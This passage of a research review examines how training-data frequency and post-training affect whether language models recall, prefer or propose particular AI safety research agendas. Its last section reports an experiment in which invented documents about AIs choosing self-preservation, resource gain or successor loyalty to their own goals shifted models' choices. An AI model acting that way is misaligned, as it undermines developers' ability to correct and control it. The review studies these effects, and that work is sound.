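In *How to inject knowledge efficiently?*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that repeating a fact beyond a certain point reduced recall. They took 28,108 facts from Wikidata, a public database, and removed passages containing those facts from a corpus of educational web pages. They then turned each fact into a sentence, such as "The capital of France is Paris", and inserted it between 10 and 10,000 times. They trained models of seven sizes, from 137 million to 3 billion parameters, from scratch on the resulting text. They tested recall with multiple-choice questions, treating whichever of the four options the model gave the highest probability as its answer.

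Recall rose with the number of insertions, then fell. With enough repetition, the models did worse than those trained without any inserted facts. Lv and colleagues describe the pattern with the formula

P(F) = aF^b e^(−cF),

where P is the share of facts recalled and F is the number of insertions of each fact. The term F^b represents the benefit of repetition, e^(−cF) represents the harm, and P is highest at F = b/c. Larger models reached their peak after fewer insertions. When the researchers increased the corpus from 58 billion tokens to 75 and then 100 billion, the peak moved to a higher number.

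Publishing a lot about an agenda is unlikely to make models recall it less well, even though recall collapsed at the top of the experiment's range. The experiment repeated all 28,108 facts at once, so 10,000 insertions of each make 281 million sentences. If a sentence is about ten tokens long, that is 2.8 billion tokens, or nearly 5% of the smallest corpus. Wei and colleagues limited their inserted text to 0.08% of their smaller corpus because Hernandez and colleagues had found that models can get much worse when repeated text makes up more than 3%. The collapse may therefore have come from filling the corpus with short, repetitive sentences, rather than from how often any one fact appeared. At 1,000 insertions the share is only about 0.5%, so a decline that began there would need another explanation.

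A safety agenda is far below these levels. Ten thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each would total 10 million tokens, less than 0.0002% of the 5.9 trillion that the largest Olmo 3 run drew on. Recall also shows no obvious decline at high counts in ordinary text. In the multilingual study, OLMo-7B recalled Russian facts almost perfectly once they appeared in over 1,000 documents.

Real documents about an agenda vary in wording, which might also protect against collapse. Lv and colleagues found little difference between using ten phrasings of each fact and using one, except in the smallest models. But they inserted each fact only 100 times in that comparison, so it doesn't show whether varied wording would help at 10,000 insertions.

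*What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports a second case of collapse, again with a very narrow set of texts. The researchers took a pretrained Llama model with 1 billion parameters and trained it on the same documents 100 times. Recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model had become better at predicting the documents. Its accuracy on unrelated tasks also dropped within ten passes. Collapse is therefore a more realistic danger when a developer trains repeatedly on a small collection than when an agenda's literature is a tiny part of a pretraining corpus.

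The same experiments suggest that frequency also has an indirect benefit. The best predictor of whether a model learned an updated fact was how often the person, place or thing involved had appeared in the model's original pretraining text. Models retained updates about common subjects only briefly, but they never learned some updates about rare subjects at all. A model may similarly learn a new development in a well-known research agenda more easily than the first papers on an obscure one.

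### Why recall says little about proposals

Frequency does cause recall, but it isn't the only cause, and rarity may no longer be much of an obstacle for the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) distinguishes between encoding a fact, or storing it in the model's parameters, and recalling it on request. In tests of 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, the most advanced models had encoded nearly all of the facts, and most of their errors were failures of recall. Reasoning before answering let models recover 40–65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't produce directly, and rare facts were among those that benefited most. Research agents usually reason at length, so they should be better at recalling an obscure agenda than the small models in most of these experiments.

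Whether a model recalls something also depends on the form of the request. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) tested a model that had learned facts as statements. The model completed those statements with 99.7% accuracy, but its accuracy was zero when it was asked for the same facts in the form of a list. With the same list request, accuracy rose to 96.3% when the researchers replaced part of the model's internal state with the state that the statement form produces. The model had learned the facts, but the list request didn't make it recall them.

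A model given an open request for a research plan could fail in the same way. Most documents about an agenda name it before describing it, so they mainly teach a model what to write once someone has mentioned the agenda. Few of them show a researcher considering the whole field and choosing that agenda.

Recall and proposal also differ because a model can explain every agenda perfectly, but it can propose one more often only by proposing others less often. Suppose ten new documents about agenda C raise the accuracy of the model's explanations of C from 50% to 95%. Even if the model proposed agendas in proportion to their frequency in the training data, C's share of proposals would rise by only about one percentage point.

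Further documents about an agenda could also keep raising its share of proposals once a model can explain it correctly, even though they by then can't improve the model's recall by much. So an experiment that found no effect on recall at that stage would not rule out an effect on what agents choose to work on.

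## Does frequency carry over from recall to preference?

Once a model can explain several agendas correctly, more documents about one of them can matter only if they change how the model uses that knowledge. The most direct change would be to make the model prefer that agenda. When the options are listed by name, the model doesn't have to recall them, so if it still leans towards the one most common in its pretraining data, the cause must be something other than recall.

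Judging that something is popular is easy to mistake for preferring it. So is using it out of habit when nobody has offered a choice, which is a matter of salience. Most research on frequency and choice measures one of these two things. None of the experiments below involves safety agendas.

### Judging what is popular

Mozafari and colleagues used their counts from Olmo 3's training text to test whether a model's popularity judgments follow frequency. They randomly drew 5,000 each of people, places, organizations, works of art and products from Wikidata. From each type, they kept the 200 names that occurred least often in the text and the 200 that occurred most often. They then questioned two models trained on that text, OLMo-3-7B and OLMo-3.1-32B.

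In the direct version, the model scored each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000, and the researchers averaged three attempts. In the pairwise version, the model chose the more popular of two names, and the researchers took the majority answer from three attempts. They then ranked the names from these choices using the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each name a strength, so that a name of strength a is chosen over one of strength b with probability a/(a + b).

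The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the training counts, averaged over the five types. A value of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Measure | All 400 names | 200 rarest | 200 most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B, direct | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| OLMo-3-7B, pairwise | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, direct | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
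| OLMo-3.1-32B, pairwise | 0.80 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.41 |

The figures for all 400 names are high partly because of how the names were chosen. Three quarters of the variation in ranks from 1 to 400 lies between the top half and the bottom half, so a model that could tell rare names from common ones but ordered each group at random would score 0.75 on average. The other two columns are more informative, and they show a moderate relationship for common names and a weak one for rare names. For rare names, the larger model's pairwise judgements reached only 0.14.

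Mozafari and colleagues conclude that models' judgements follow the training text more closely than real-world popularity. That comparison also needs the correlation between the judgements and the page views, but the table only gives correlations with the training counts. The best support for their conclusion comes from the rare names, where the judgements still correlate slightly with the counts. Page views hardly correlate with the counts for these names, so popularity on Wikipedia can't explain that result.

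Even a perfect correlation would not be evidence of preference, because the researchers asked which name was more popular, and an accurate answer should follow popularity. The model is reporting something it has learned about the world, which is closer to recall. A research agent told to find a neglected project could use the same knowledge to avoid agenda A.

### Popular answers that are wrong

A harder test gives the model a good reason to choose the less popular option. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) did this with 12,210 multiple-choice questions, most of which had obscure right answers. GPT-4o wrote 20 wrong answers of varying popularity for each question, and the researchers used them to build several versions of the question with the same right answer and different wrong ones. In the most extreme version, all three wrong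 answers were more popular than the right one.

The researchers measured popularity by Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2024, rescaled so that the most viewed option in each question scored 1. How often people look up a name isn't the same as how often it appears in training text, so the researchers compared page views with the probability that each model gave to the name on its own. The correlation averaged 0.70 across 22 models, so page views are a reasonable stand-in for how familiar a name is to a model.

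The main result is a correlation between whether a model answered correctly and how popular its chosen option was. In the harshest version, average correlations for the model families ranged from −0.76 for Phi to −0.95 for Falcon. Abdallah and colleagues take this as evidence that every family has a strong bias towards popular answers.

Most of that correlation comes from the design. The right answer is always the least popular option, so every mistake is a choice of something more popular, whatever the reason for it. Suppose a model ignores popularity and gets a share p of the questions right. If the right answers all have lower popularity scores than the wrong ones, and no two scores are equal, the rank correlation is

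−√(3p(1 − p)).

At the models' average accuracy of 44%, this gives −0.86. The researchers found an average of −0.88. Equal scores can push the figure closer to −1, and they are common here because every question has an option that scores 1.

The paper's abstract also states that models chose popular wrong answers 66% of the time. That figure matches the result for one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on one set of questions. The model got 69% of those questions wrong, and it also got 69% wrong when the wrong options were picked at random.

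Accuracy is a fairer measure, because the questions and right answers stay the same. Averaged over all models and question sets, it was 42.5% with random wrong answers and 43.8% with the most popular ones, so popular wrong answers did not lower it. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names may suit a question less well and so be easier to rule out. That could hide a real preference for popular options, but the average result is not evidence of one.

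More capable models did lose accuracy. On 874 multi-step questions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from 65.1% with random wrong answers to 58.7% with popular ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 62.8% to 55.4%. The reasoning model o1-mini fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. The frequency view predicts these drops, and they are the paper's best evidence that popularity affects a choice.

Another version also separates the effect of popularity from knowledge of the right answer. The right answer was "None of the above", and the other options were one very popular name and two obscure ones, all wrong. Models chose "None of the above" 11% of the time and the popular name 34% of the time, which leaves 55% for the two obscure names, or about 27% each. So when models failed to notice that all three names were wrong, they favoured the popular one only slightly.

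The researchers also checked whether models chose wrongly because they didn't know the answer. Five models first answered without seeing any options. On the questions they got right, their accuracy fell to 52% when they had to choose between the right answer and three wrong answers that were more popular. Something about the multiple-choice test made them abandon answers they knew. To attribute that to popularity, we would need their accuracy on the same questions with obscure wrong answers.

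### Changing how often two things appear together

Famous and obscure things differ in more than their page views and training counts, which makes the effect of frequency hard to isolate. Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, avoided this problem by inventing 50 pairs of people and controlling what models read about them.

For example, one pair of people might be Ana and Ben, and two invented institutions might be Northfield and Southgate. Each person appears in 40 training sentences. At the lowest level of exposure, each has two sentences linking them to Northfield and two linking them to Southgate. At the highest level, Ana has 28 linking her to Northfield and two to Southgate, while Ben has two linking him to Northfield and 28 to Southgate. The remaining sentences state neutral facts. Ana and Ben therefore appear equally often at every level, and only the strength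 of their links to the institutions changes.

The researchers took three existing models with about 3 billion parameters each and trained only the last few layers on these sentences for two passes. They ran each of five exposure levels with three random seeds, which changed the order of the sentences, and started from the original model every time.

Each test question gave short biographies of both people and asked which of them fitted a description. The biographies showed that the answer was Ana. Both mentioned the same institution, Northfield in one version of the question and Southgate in the other, so the institution did not help to choose between them. A model that relied only on the biographies would treat the two versions alike, but one influenced by the training sentences would lean further towards Ben in the Southgate version.

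To measure this, the researchers subtracted the average log-probability per token of Ana's name from that of Ben's. They then subtracted the difference for Northfield from the difference for Southgate. The slope is the rise in this number from the lowest to the highest level of exposure, on a straight line fitted to all five levels.

| Model | Lowest exposure | Highest exposure | Mean slope | Slopes for the three seeds |
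|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.002 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.020, 0.042, 0.099 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.028 | 0.232 | 0.221 | 0.159, 0.165, 0.338 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.013 | 0.564 | 0.531 | 0.359, 0.616, 0.618 |

All nine slopes are positive. Only the links differed between exposure levels, so this is good evidence that repeating a link makes a model favour one named option over another, even when the prompt supports the other.

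The size of the effect is much less consistent. The mean slope for Ministral is about ten times that for Llama, although the models are of similar size and are given the same sentences. Suppose Ana's and Ben's names are each four tokens long. At the highest exposure, replacing Northfield with Southgate multiplies the probability of Ben's whole name relative to Ana's by e^(4 × 0.064), or about 1.3, in Llama. In Ministral the factor is e^(4 × 0.564), or about 9.5.

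So the number of documents does not by itself determine how far a model's choices will shift. A group that published 100 documents about agenda C might noticeably change what one developer's model favours and hardly affect another's. An estimate from one open model would be a poor guide to the rest. The experiment doesn't explain why the models differed. The same training settings may have altered some models more than others, or Llama may have learned the invented facts less well.

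A large shift also may not change the answer. If Ana's name starts out 100 times as likely as Ben's, a 9.5-fold shift toward Ben still leaves Ana's name much more likely. The slopes describe changes in probability, and few answers may have changed.

The training was also very different from pretraining. The models were trained on 4,000 short sentences, all about these people, immediately before the test. In pretraining, the same sentences would be scattered among trillions of tokens, and the model might forget them. So the direction of the effect is more likely than its size to carry over to pretraining.

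The theory behind the experiment comes from Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, who treat an answer as the outcome of a contest between associations that a model has learned. In the form used for the experiment, the odds of the right answer r against the wrong answer w are proportional to

[π(r) / π(w)] × [P(q | r) / P(q | w)].

Here π(r) and π(w) measure how common the association behind each answer is in the pretraining text, and P(q | r) and P(q | w) are the probabilities of the question's wording given each association. The formula combines Bayes' rule with the assumption that models learn these quantities from that text.

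If the same reasoning applied to agendas, a request would have to fit agenda C 90 times as well as agenda A to make the two equally likely. Frequency should therefore matter most when the request is vague. An open request for a safety project, for example, fits both agendas about equally, so A would keep its whole advantage. A would lose that advantage if the request included details that only C could satisfy.

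Models sometimes follow a familiar association even when it conflicts with a clear requirement. In an example from Hu and colleagues, someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be at the car wash. On 500 everyday questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. The researchers chose the associations from a collection of word associations and did not count how often they occur in any training text. The errors are therefore consistent with an effect of frequency but don't show that frequency caused them.

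### Habits in programming

The experiments so far gave models a set of options, but in practical work a model often has to choose a tool that nobody has mentioned. In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages*, Twist, Harman and colleagues (2025) studied two such choices in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most of their results concern salience rather than the preferences named in the title.

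A library is ready-made code that a program can use. The researchers gave the models 525 Python tasks and told them to use an external library without saying which. NumPy, a very common library for numerical work, appeared in responses to 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solutions did not use it. The instruction to use some library probably accounts for part of this. Each model used 32 to 39 libraries, which the researchers regard as a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the tasks may not have required many more.

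The differences are clearest between established libraries and newer rivals that do similar work. The researchers picked rivals that were gaining stars, a kind of public bookmark on the code-sharing site GitHub, faster than the established libraries.

| Work | Established library | Share | Newer or faster-growing rival | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation tasks | pandas | 58% | Polars | 0% |
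| Starting a web server | Flask | 88% | FastAPI | 9% |
| Starting a distributed computing project | Dask | 52% | Ray | 16% |

Each of these habits may be reasonable. An established library has more users, more documentation and more predictable behavior, which are good reasons to choose it. On the merit view, a sensible programmer might make the same choices.

The choice of programming language is harder to defend. Twist and colleagues described five projects where speed or close control of the computer mattered, such as a trading platform that must respond with very little delay. Python is relatively slow for such work, and programmers usually use languages such as C++ or Rust instead. Each of the eight models wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model ever used Rust. For the trading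 platform, seven models used Python more than any other language. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which wrote 63% of its versions in Java and 30% in C++.

The models often recommended better languages than the ones they used. When the researchers asked them to rank the best languages for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Models generally ranked Python low for these projects, or left it out, but still wrote their code in it.

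It is uncertain whether frequency caused these habits, because the researchers did not measure how often anything appeared in the models' training data. They point out that Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produced. They suspect that the models' developers gave Python extra weight in the training data, or that post-training encouraged its use. If the developers gave it extra weight, frequency would still be the cause, but only frequency in the final training mix, which people who publish code or essays don't control.

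The models are also old, and none of them worked as an agent. Twist and colleagues cite early evidence that coding agents working in existing projects use a wider range of libraries. An agent that reads a project's code before adding to it has context these models lacked.

### News sources whose ranking the counts did not predict

The best measurements of preference come from *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave twelve models pairs of articles that had the same meaning but named different sources, and asked which was better. They also controlled for the order of the articles, so a consistent choice reflects a preference for the source.

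Larger models had strong preferences among news outlets and ranked them in similar orders. These preferences also affected choices between real articles. For each of 3,855 news events, a model chose between three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names between the articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Telling the models to ignore their opinions of the outlets made little difference.

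Language models seem more likely to prefer a source when its name is familiar. GPT-4.1-Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when given the full name, but in only 53% when given the account name @apfactcheck. It treated the web address much like the full name, so it may not have connected the account name with the organization. Models could likewise favor a safety agenda less when it is listed under an unfamiliar name.

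But familiarity alone can't explain the results, because models' preference for the same name changed with the subject of the papers. Models preferred the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons when the papers were about health and medicine, and in 19% when they were about computer vision. The journal's total number of mentions is the same in both cases. To explain the difference, a count would have to measure how often the journal appears with a particular subject. Similarly, co-occurrence counts predicted recall better than counts of single names.

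A model's stated preferences were also an unreliable guide to what it would do. When GPT-4.1-Nano was asked which online shop was better, the share of comparisons each shop won varied widely, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. When the model chose between identical products from those shops, the standard deviation fell below 4 points.

Khan and colleagues then tested whether co-occurrence counts could explain the models' ranking of news outlets. Their prompt asked for the article that best met journalistic standards, so they searched ten public corpora for documents containing both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". The counts did not match the rankings. Fox News, for example, appeared in many of these documents but ranked low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high.

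This result deserves a lot of weight because Khan and colleagues compared counts with an actual preference, whereas Mozafari and colleagues compared them with judgements of popularity, and the counts failed to predict the preference. The phrase was a natural choice because it came from the question the models had to answer. If every document that connects an outlet with journalistic standards made a model more likely to choose that outlet, Fox News should have done well.

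The count is a weak test of the frequency view in general, though, mainly because it can't distinguish praise from criticism. People often write about journalistic standards when they think someone has broken them. Suppose the phrase appears with outlet X in 1,000 documents, 800 critical and 200 favourable, and with outlet Y in 300 documents, 50 critical and 250 favourable. X has a much higher raw count, but Y has more favourable documents and a much better reputation. A model that had learned the balance of opinion in its training text would prefer Y.

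The phrase "journalistic standards" is also a narrow measure of reputation. A model can learn that an outlet is reliable from documents that never use the phrase, such as those that call the outlet accurate or reports from other outlets that repeat its stories. Counting by whole document also picks up long pages where the outlet's name and the phrase are unrelated.

The researchers also didn't have the models' own training data. They assumed that public corpora would overlap with it heavily, but found that the counts varied substantially between corpora. They based their conclusion on a visual comparison and a few examples, without a correlation coefficient to show how weak the relationship was. Post-training may also shape the preferences, since two models that different developers had built from the same pretrained Llama model ranked the sources quite differently.

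The result is therefore strong evidence against the simplest version of the frequency view, in which any mention helps, but much weaker evidence against a version in which models absorb the balance of favourable and unfavourable text. It is also compatible with the experiment on Ana and Ben, where every sentence about Northfield linked a person to it, so more sentences always meant more support for the link. Documents about an outlet's standards, by contrast, can support opposite conclusions.

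A better test would use an OLMo model, because researchers can search its training text. They could find passages that discuss each outlet's reliability in any wording, classify them as favourable, critical or neutral, and compare the number in each category with the model's ranking. They should also count all mentions of each outlet to see whether familiarity predicts the ranking better than reputation does.

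Counts of documents about a safety agenda also need to separate those that argue for it from those that argue against it. If 600 of the 900 documents about agenda A argued against it, a model might recall A more readily than any other agenda and still advise against working on it.

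## Does post-training override what pretraining taught?

Most of the models in these preference studies had been post-trained, so their choices reflected ratings and example answers as well as the pretraining text. Post-training may have strengthened the influence of document counts instead of weakening it.

### How ratings can sharpen frequency

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the sharpening to raters' preference for text that the pretrained model was already likely to produce. On this account, tuning would make the model's output less varied even if the developer measured the raters' preferences perfectly.

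As before, p(x) is the pretrained model's probability of proposing plan x, R(x) is the plan's rating and β is the weight on the penalty for change. The developer looks for the tuned probabilities π(x) that maximize

Σ π(x) R(x) − β Σ π(x) log[π(x)/p(x)].

The first sum is the average rating. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the tuned model has moved from the pretrained one and is zero if nothing has changed. Combining the two sums gives

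−β Σ π(x) log[π(x) / (p(x) e^(R(x)/β))].

Apart from a constant, this is −β times the KL divergence between π and the distribution proportional to p(x) e^(R(x)/β). A KL divergence is never negative, so the developer does best by making it zero, which means setting π equal to that distribution.

Raters who like typical text add α log p(x) to a plan's true quality, Q(x), so that R(x) = Q(x) + α log p(x). Since e^((α/β) log p(x)) is the same as p(x)^(α/β), the tuned model's probabilities are proportional to

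p(x)^(1 + α/β) × e^(Q(x)/β).

If α is positive, the power is greater than 1, and plans that were already common gain at the expense of rare ones.

If α equals β, the power is 2, which has the same effect as a temperature of 0.5. If agendas A, B and C are equally good, their shares go from 90%, 9% and 1% to about 99%, 1% and 0.01%, and A becomes 8,100 times as likely as C. The chance of seeing C at least once in 100 sessions falls from 63% to about 1%.

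A better plan can still win, but agenda C now needs a quality lead of about 4.5(α + β), instead of 4.5β, to become as likely as A. A slight preference for C is therefore no longer enough under a light penalty, because C has to be better by at least 4.5α even as β approaches zero. When plans are equally good, a light penalty makes the model propose the most common one almost every time.

### Do raters prefer typical ideas or typical wording?

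To look for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They found 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The more helpful answer in each pair tended to be the one to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the pretrained model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of 0.07.

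Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, though. The one in more ordinary, predictable prose may also be clearer, and a rater who marks it as more helpful for that reason isn't biased. Some of the estimated α could therefore reflect differences in Q.

A bigger problem with applying the result to research agendas is that the researchers measured probability per token. Suppose two plans are each 500 tokens long and equally natural in their wording, but one is for agenda A and the other for agenda C, which was 90 times less likely. The difference of ln 90, spread over 500 tokens, is 0.009 per token. Multiplied by 0.57, it changes the rating by only about 0.005. The HelpSteer result is therefore good evidence that raters like typical wording, but little evidence that they would mark down a fluent plan because its idea was unusual.

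Raters might still favor plans built on familiar ideas. Zhang and colleagues cite the mere-exposure effect, people's tendency to like things more after encountering them often, which could apply to ideas as much as to phrases. Researchers could test this directly by giving raters plans for common and rare agendas, matched in wording and quality.

Raters' preferences also can't explain all of the narrowing. Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model built from Llama 3.1 70B. Their score is 100% minus the average similarity between poems written from the same prompt. The pretrained model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and to 10.8% after training on pairs of better and worse answers. About 70% of the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, before the model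 was trained on anyone's preferences between answers.

Training a model to imitate examples doesn't have to narrow its answers. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, the effect depends on the model and the dataset, and fine-tuning can also correct a model whose answers are too varied. The chat format may cause some of the narrowing. Yun, An and colleagues found in *The Price of Format* that the markers separating user and assistant turns make answers to open-ended requests more alike, even at high temperatures. If the format is the cause, post-training could narrow an agent's proposals even if the raters had no opinions about research.

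### Getting the variety back

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, with the probability of each, instead of one joke. They reason that a tuned model gives the most typical response to any request, which is a very familiar joke when the user asks for one, and a varied set when the user asks for a range of jokes with probabilities. With this method, which they call verbalized sampling, Tulu's poems kept 66.8% of the pretrained model's variety, compared with 23.8% with an ordinary request.

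In one test, researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet to list US states with probabilities, a method called verbalized sampling. They averaged ten trials and compared the result with how often each state's name appears in RedPajama, a public pretraining corpus. The two distributions were close, with a KL divergence of 0.12. When they asked for one state at a time, the model repeatedly answered California or Texas. They also put 40 questions with many valid answers to a range of models. Verbalized sampling brought the answers closer to the corpus proportions and covered more of the valid ones, with almost no loss of accuracy.

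So post-training had not erased the proportions. The model could still reproduce them approximately, although its ordinary answers were much more concentrated. The stated probabilities may also partly reflect general knowledge, because a model could produce similar numbers from information about which states are large and famous, without retaining the counts.

Verbalized sampling asks a model for several answers and their probabilities, but asking for the probabilities may matter less than asking for several answers. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, a plain request for five jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. Verbalized sampling added more for poems, where the scores were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares the method with a plain request for all possible answers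 to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked plainly and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 93.8%.

Either kind of prompt would help agenda C appear on a list. But which agenda a research agent works on also depends on how it picks from the list. Suppose a tuned model lists all three agendas with their original probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%. If the agent gives each agenda an equal chance, C gets a third of the projects. If it picks in proportion to the stated probabilities, C gets 1%, and if it always picks the most probable agenda, C gets none. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking only for responses with a probability below some threshold, and found that lower thresholds produced more variety. A threshold of 10% would exclude A from this list, and one of 5% would leave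 only C.

This somewhat supports the context view, since one sentence in the instructions can undo much of the narrowing. It is also consistent with a weak form of the frequency view, because the proportions that sentence restores look like those in the pretraining text.

### Settling on a topic before writing

A post-trained model seems to narrow its options very early. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) gave a pretrained model and its post-trained version eight open requests. One asked the model to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and others asked for topics such as a sport, a chemical element or a philosopher. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a temperature of 1, which leaves a model's probabilities unchanged. For all eight requests, the post-trained model named fewer different topics and repeated its most common one more often.

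They then tested whether the model had picked its topic before it wrote anything. They took a few words, such as "Haggis is", from the model's own answer to a request to describe haggis, and had it continue from them. When these words followed the open request about food instead, the post-trained model's predictions were less certain for each of the next few hundred tokens. The pretrained model's predictions became more certain, as one would expect if it had no topic until those words supplied one.

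In a further experiment, G. and Lindsey told Llama-3.1-70B to answer an open request and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. When nobody had, it correctly reported that the words were its own. They then replaced the model's stored internal state for the user's words with the state from a request about a particular topic, such as haggis. The model now reported that someone else had written the beginning, although the answer had not changed. They could produce this error in all eight domains, though in some only by making the swap at a later point. The model apparently stores its choice of topic with the user's request and compares the answer with that choice.

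If research agents work in the same way, an agent told to choose a safety project may have settled on one before it writes its first sentence of reasoning. Its comparison of the options could then partly be a defence of that choice. However, G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and models well behind the current best, and they did not study agents. An agent's context is full of search results, files and program output that the model did not write, and nobody knows how well an early intention persists there.

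The experiment also doesn't show which topic will become most common after tuning. The sharpening formula predicts that it will usually be the pretrained model's most common topic, produced even more often. But a model can also narrow onto something that appeared mainly in the post-training data, as in the case of Elias and the lighthouse. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to check whether the pretrained and tuned models name the same food most often, and how often that food appears in the pretraining text.

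G. and Lindsey found a second effect that could keep an agent on its first plan, which is that a post-trained model's uncertainty depends on whose text it is reading. The post-trained version of Llama-3.1-70B had a median uncertainty of 0.02 nats per token on its own chat responses, which is almost complete certainty. On ordinary web text the median was 1.74 nats, about the same as an even choice between six tokens. Part of the gap comes from the kind of text, but when five post-trained models answered the same prompts, each was more certain when reading its own answers than when reading the others'. The pretrained version of Llama showed almost no such difference. An agent will therefore probably be more confident when continuing its own plan than when continuing someone else's, regardless of the plan's quality.

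### Conduct learned from text about AI

All of this concerns variety, but pretraining could also leave a model with behavioral tendencies that later training does not remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. Of existing experiments, this one comes closest to testing Turner's idea of self-fulfilling misalignment.

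They trained four models, each on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training. The first model had ordinary data. For the second, they removed documents that mentioned AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters negatively, about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two models had the ordinary data plus invented documents, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's invented documents showed AIs behaving badly when faced with a high-stakes decision, while the other's showed them behaving well. These documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, stories and film summaries, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

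To measure the effect, the researchers used 4,174 questions that each described a situation and offered two actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The bad action always offered some practical benefit, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The researchers put every question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

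The researchers derived 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and wrote about 2,800 good and 2,800 bad documents for each. The other 1,503 came from a textbook and had no matching documents. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
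| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about good behaviour had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. The evidence about bad behaviour is much weaker. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, so 51% may reflect guessing more than a tendency to choose badly, and the added documents didn't change the answers to the textbook questions. The second row doesn't isolate the influence of frightening stories, because the researchers removed neutral discussion of AI along with the negative portrayals.

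All four models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of 2.15 million example conversations, each used twice, and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When the prompt also told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary data chose the bad action 34% of the time, and the one with added good behaviour chose it 9% of the time. The difference had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 25, so by this measure most of what pretraining had taught survived.

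After post-training, the model that had read about bad behaviour chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Whatever the reason, the direction of an effect before post-training does not reliably predict its direction afterwards. Extra documents that made a pretrained model favour a research agenda might in principle make it disfavour that agenda after post-training.

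The timing of the documents also mattered. When the researchers added them only in the last 1% of training, using about a tenth as many tokens, the post-trained model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were spread throughout training. Before post-training, the late documents had a larger effect than the spread-out ones. Counting how often an idea appears in the training data would not capture this effect of timing. A developer can place a small collection of documents near the end of training, but someone who publishes on the web can't control when a model is trained on their work.

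How far the results apply to commercial models is uncertain. The post-training was fairly gentle, and its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing a model, not a model deceiving people or seeking power. The effects of pretraining may have lasted because post-training did little to counter them. Post-training also did not include reinforcement learning on the kinds of tasks that developers now use to build agents. Each training run was too expensive to repeat with a different random seed, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the drop from 45% to 9%. The good documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

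One objection to the headline figure is that the documents closely resembled the test. For each matching question, the model had trained on thousands of accounts of an AI in a similar situation choosing one of the two actions. The results on the textbook questions partly address this objection, but those questions had the same two-choice format and covered the same kinds of danger. They show that the lesson extends to new situations of a familiar type, but they don't show a general change in the model's character.

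For safety agendas, the main limitation is that the experiment measured conduct. A model's refusal to deceive its developers doesn't indicate whether it favors working on agenda A or agenda C, and an honest model could still propose the most popular project every time. The questions also named both actions, so they measured preference rather than proposal, as this report uses those terms.

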